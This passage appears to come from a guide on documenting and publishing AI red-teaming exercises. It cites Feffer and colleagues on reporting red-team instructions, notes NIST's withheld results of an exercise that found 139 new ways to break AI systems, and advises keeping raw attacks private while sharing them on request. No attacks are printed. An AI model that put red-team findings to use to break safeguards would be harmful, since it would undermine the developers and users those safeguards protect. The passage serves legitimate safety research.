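| Answers about what participants thought the organisers wanted | Check for demand that the instructions don't reveal |

Feffer and colleagues call results published without their instructions "uninterpretable". If the exact wording would be dangerous to release, they recommend describing it along the thirteen dimensions in their review. NIST published its briefings for red-teamers and field testers in full, so anyone can reuse them. But The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reported that NIST had not released the results of a two-day exercise in Virginia, where about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems.

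An event should not make its complete archive public, because the archive may contain working attacks and private information. Feffer and colleagues keep their raw attacks off the public internet and offer them on request to researchers and to safety teams at the developers concerned. An event could restrict access to its prompts in the same way and still publish the rest of the table. If it scores how harmful a requested output would be, it should label that score "severity of request", not "intent".
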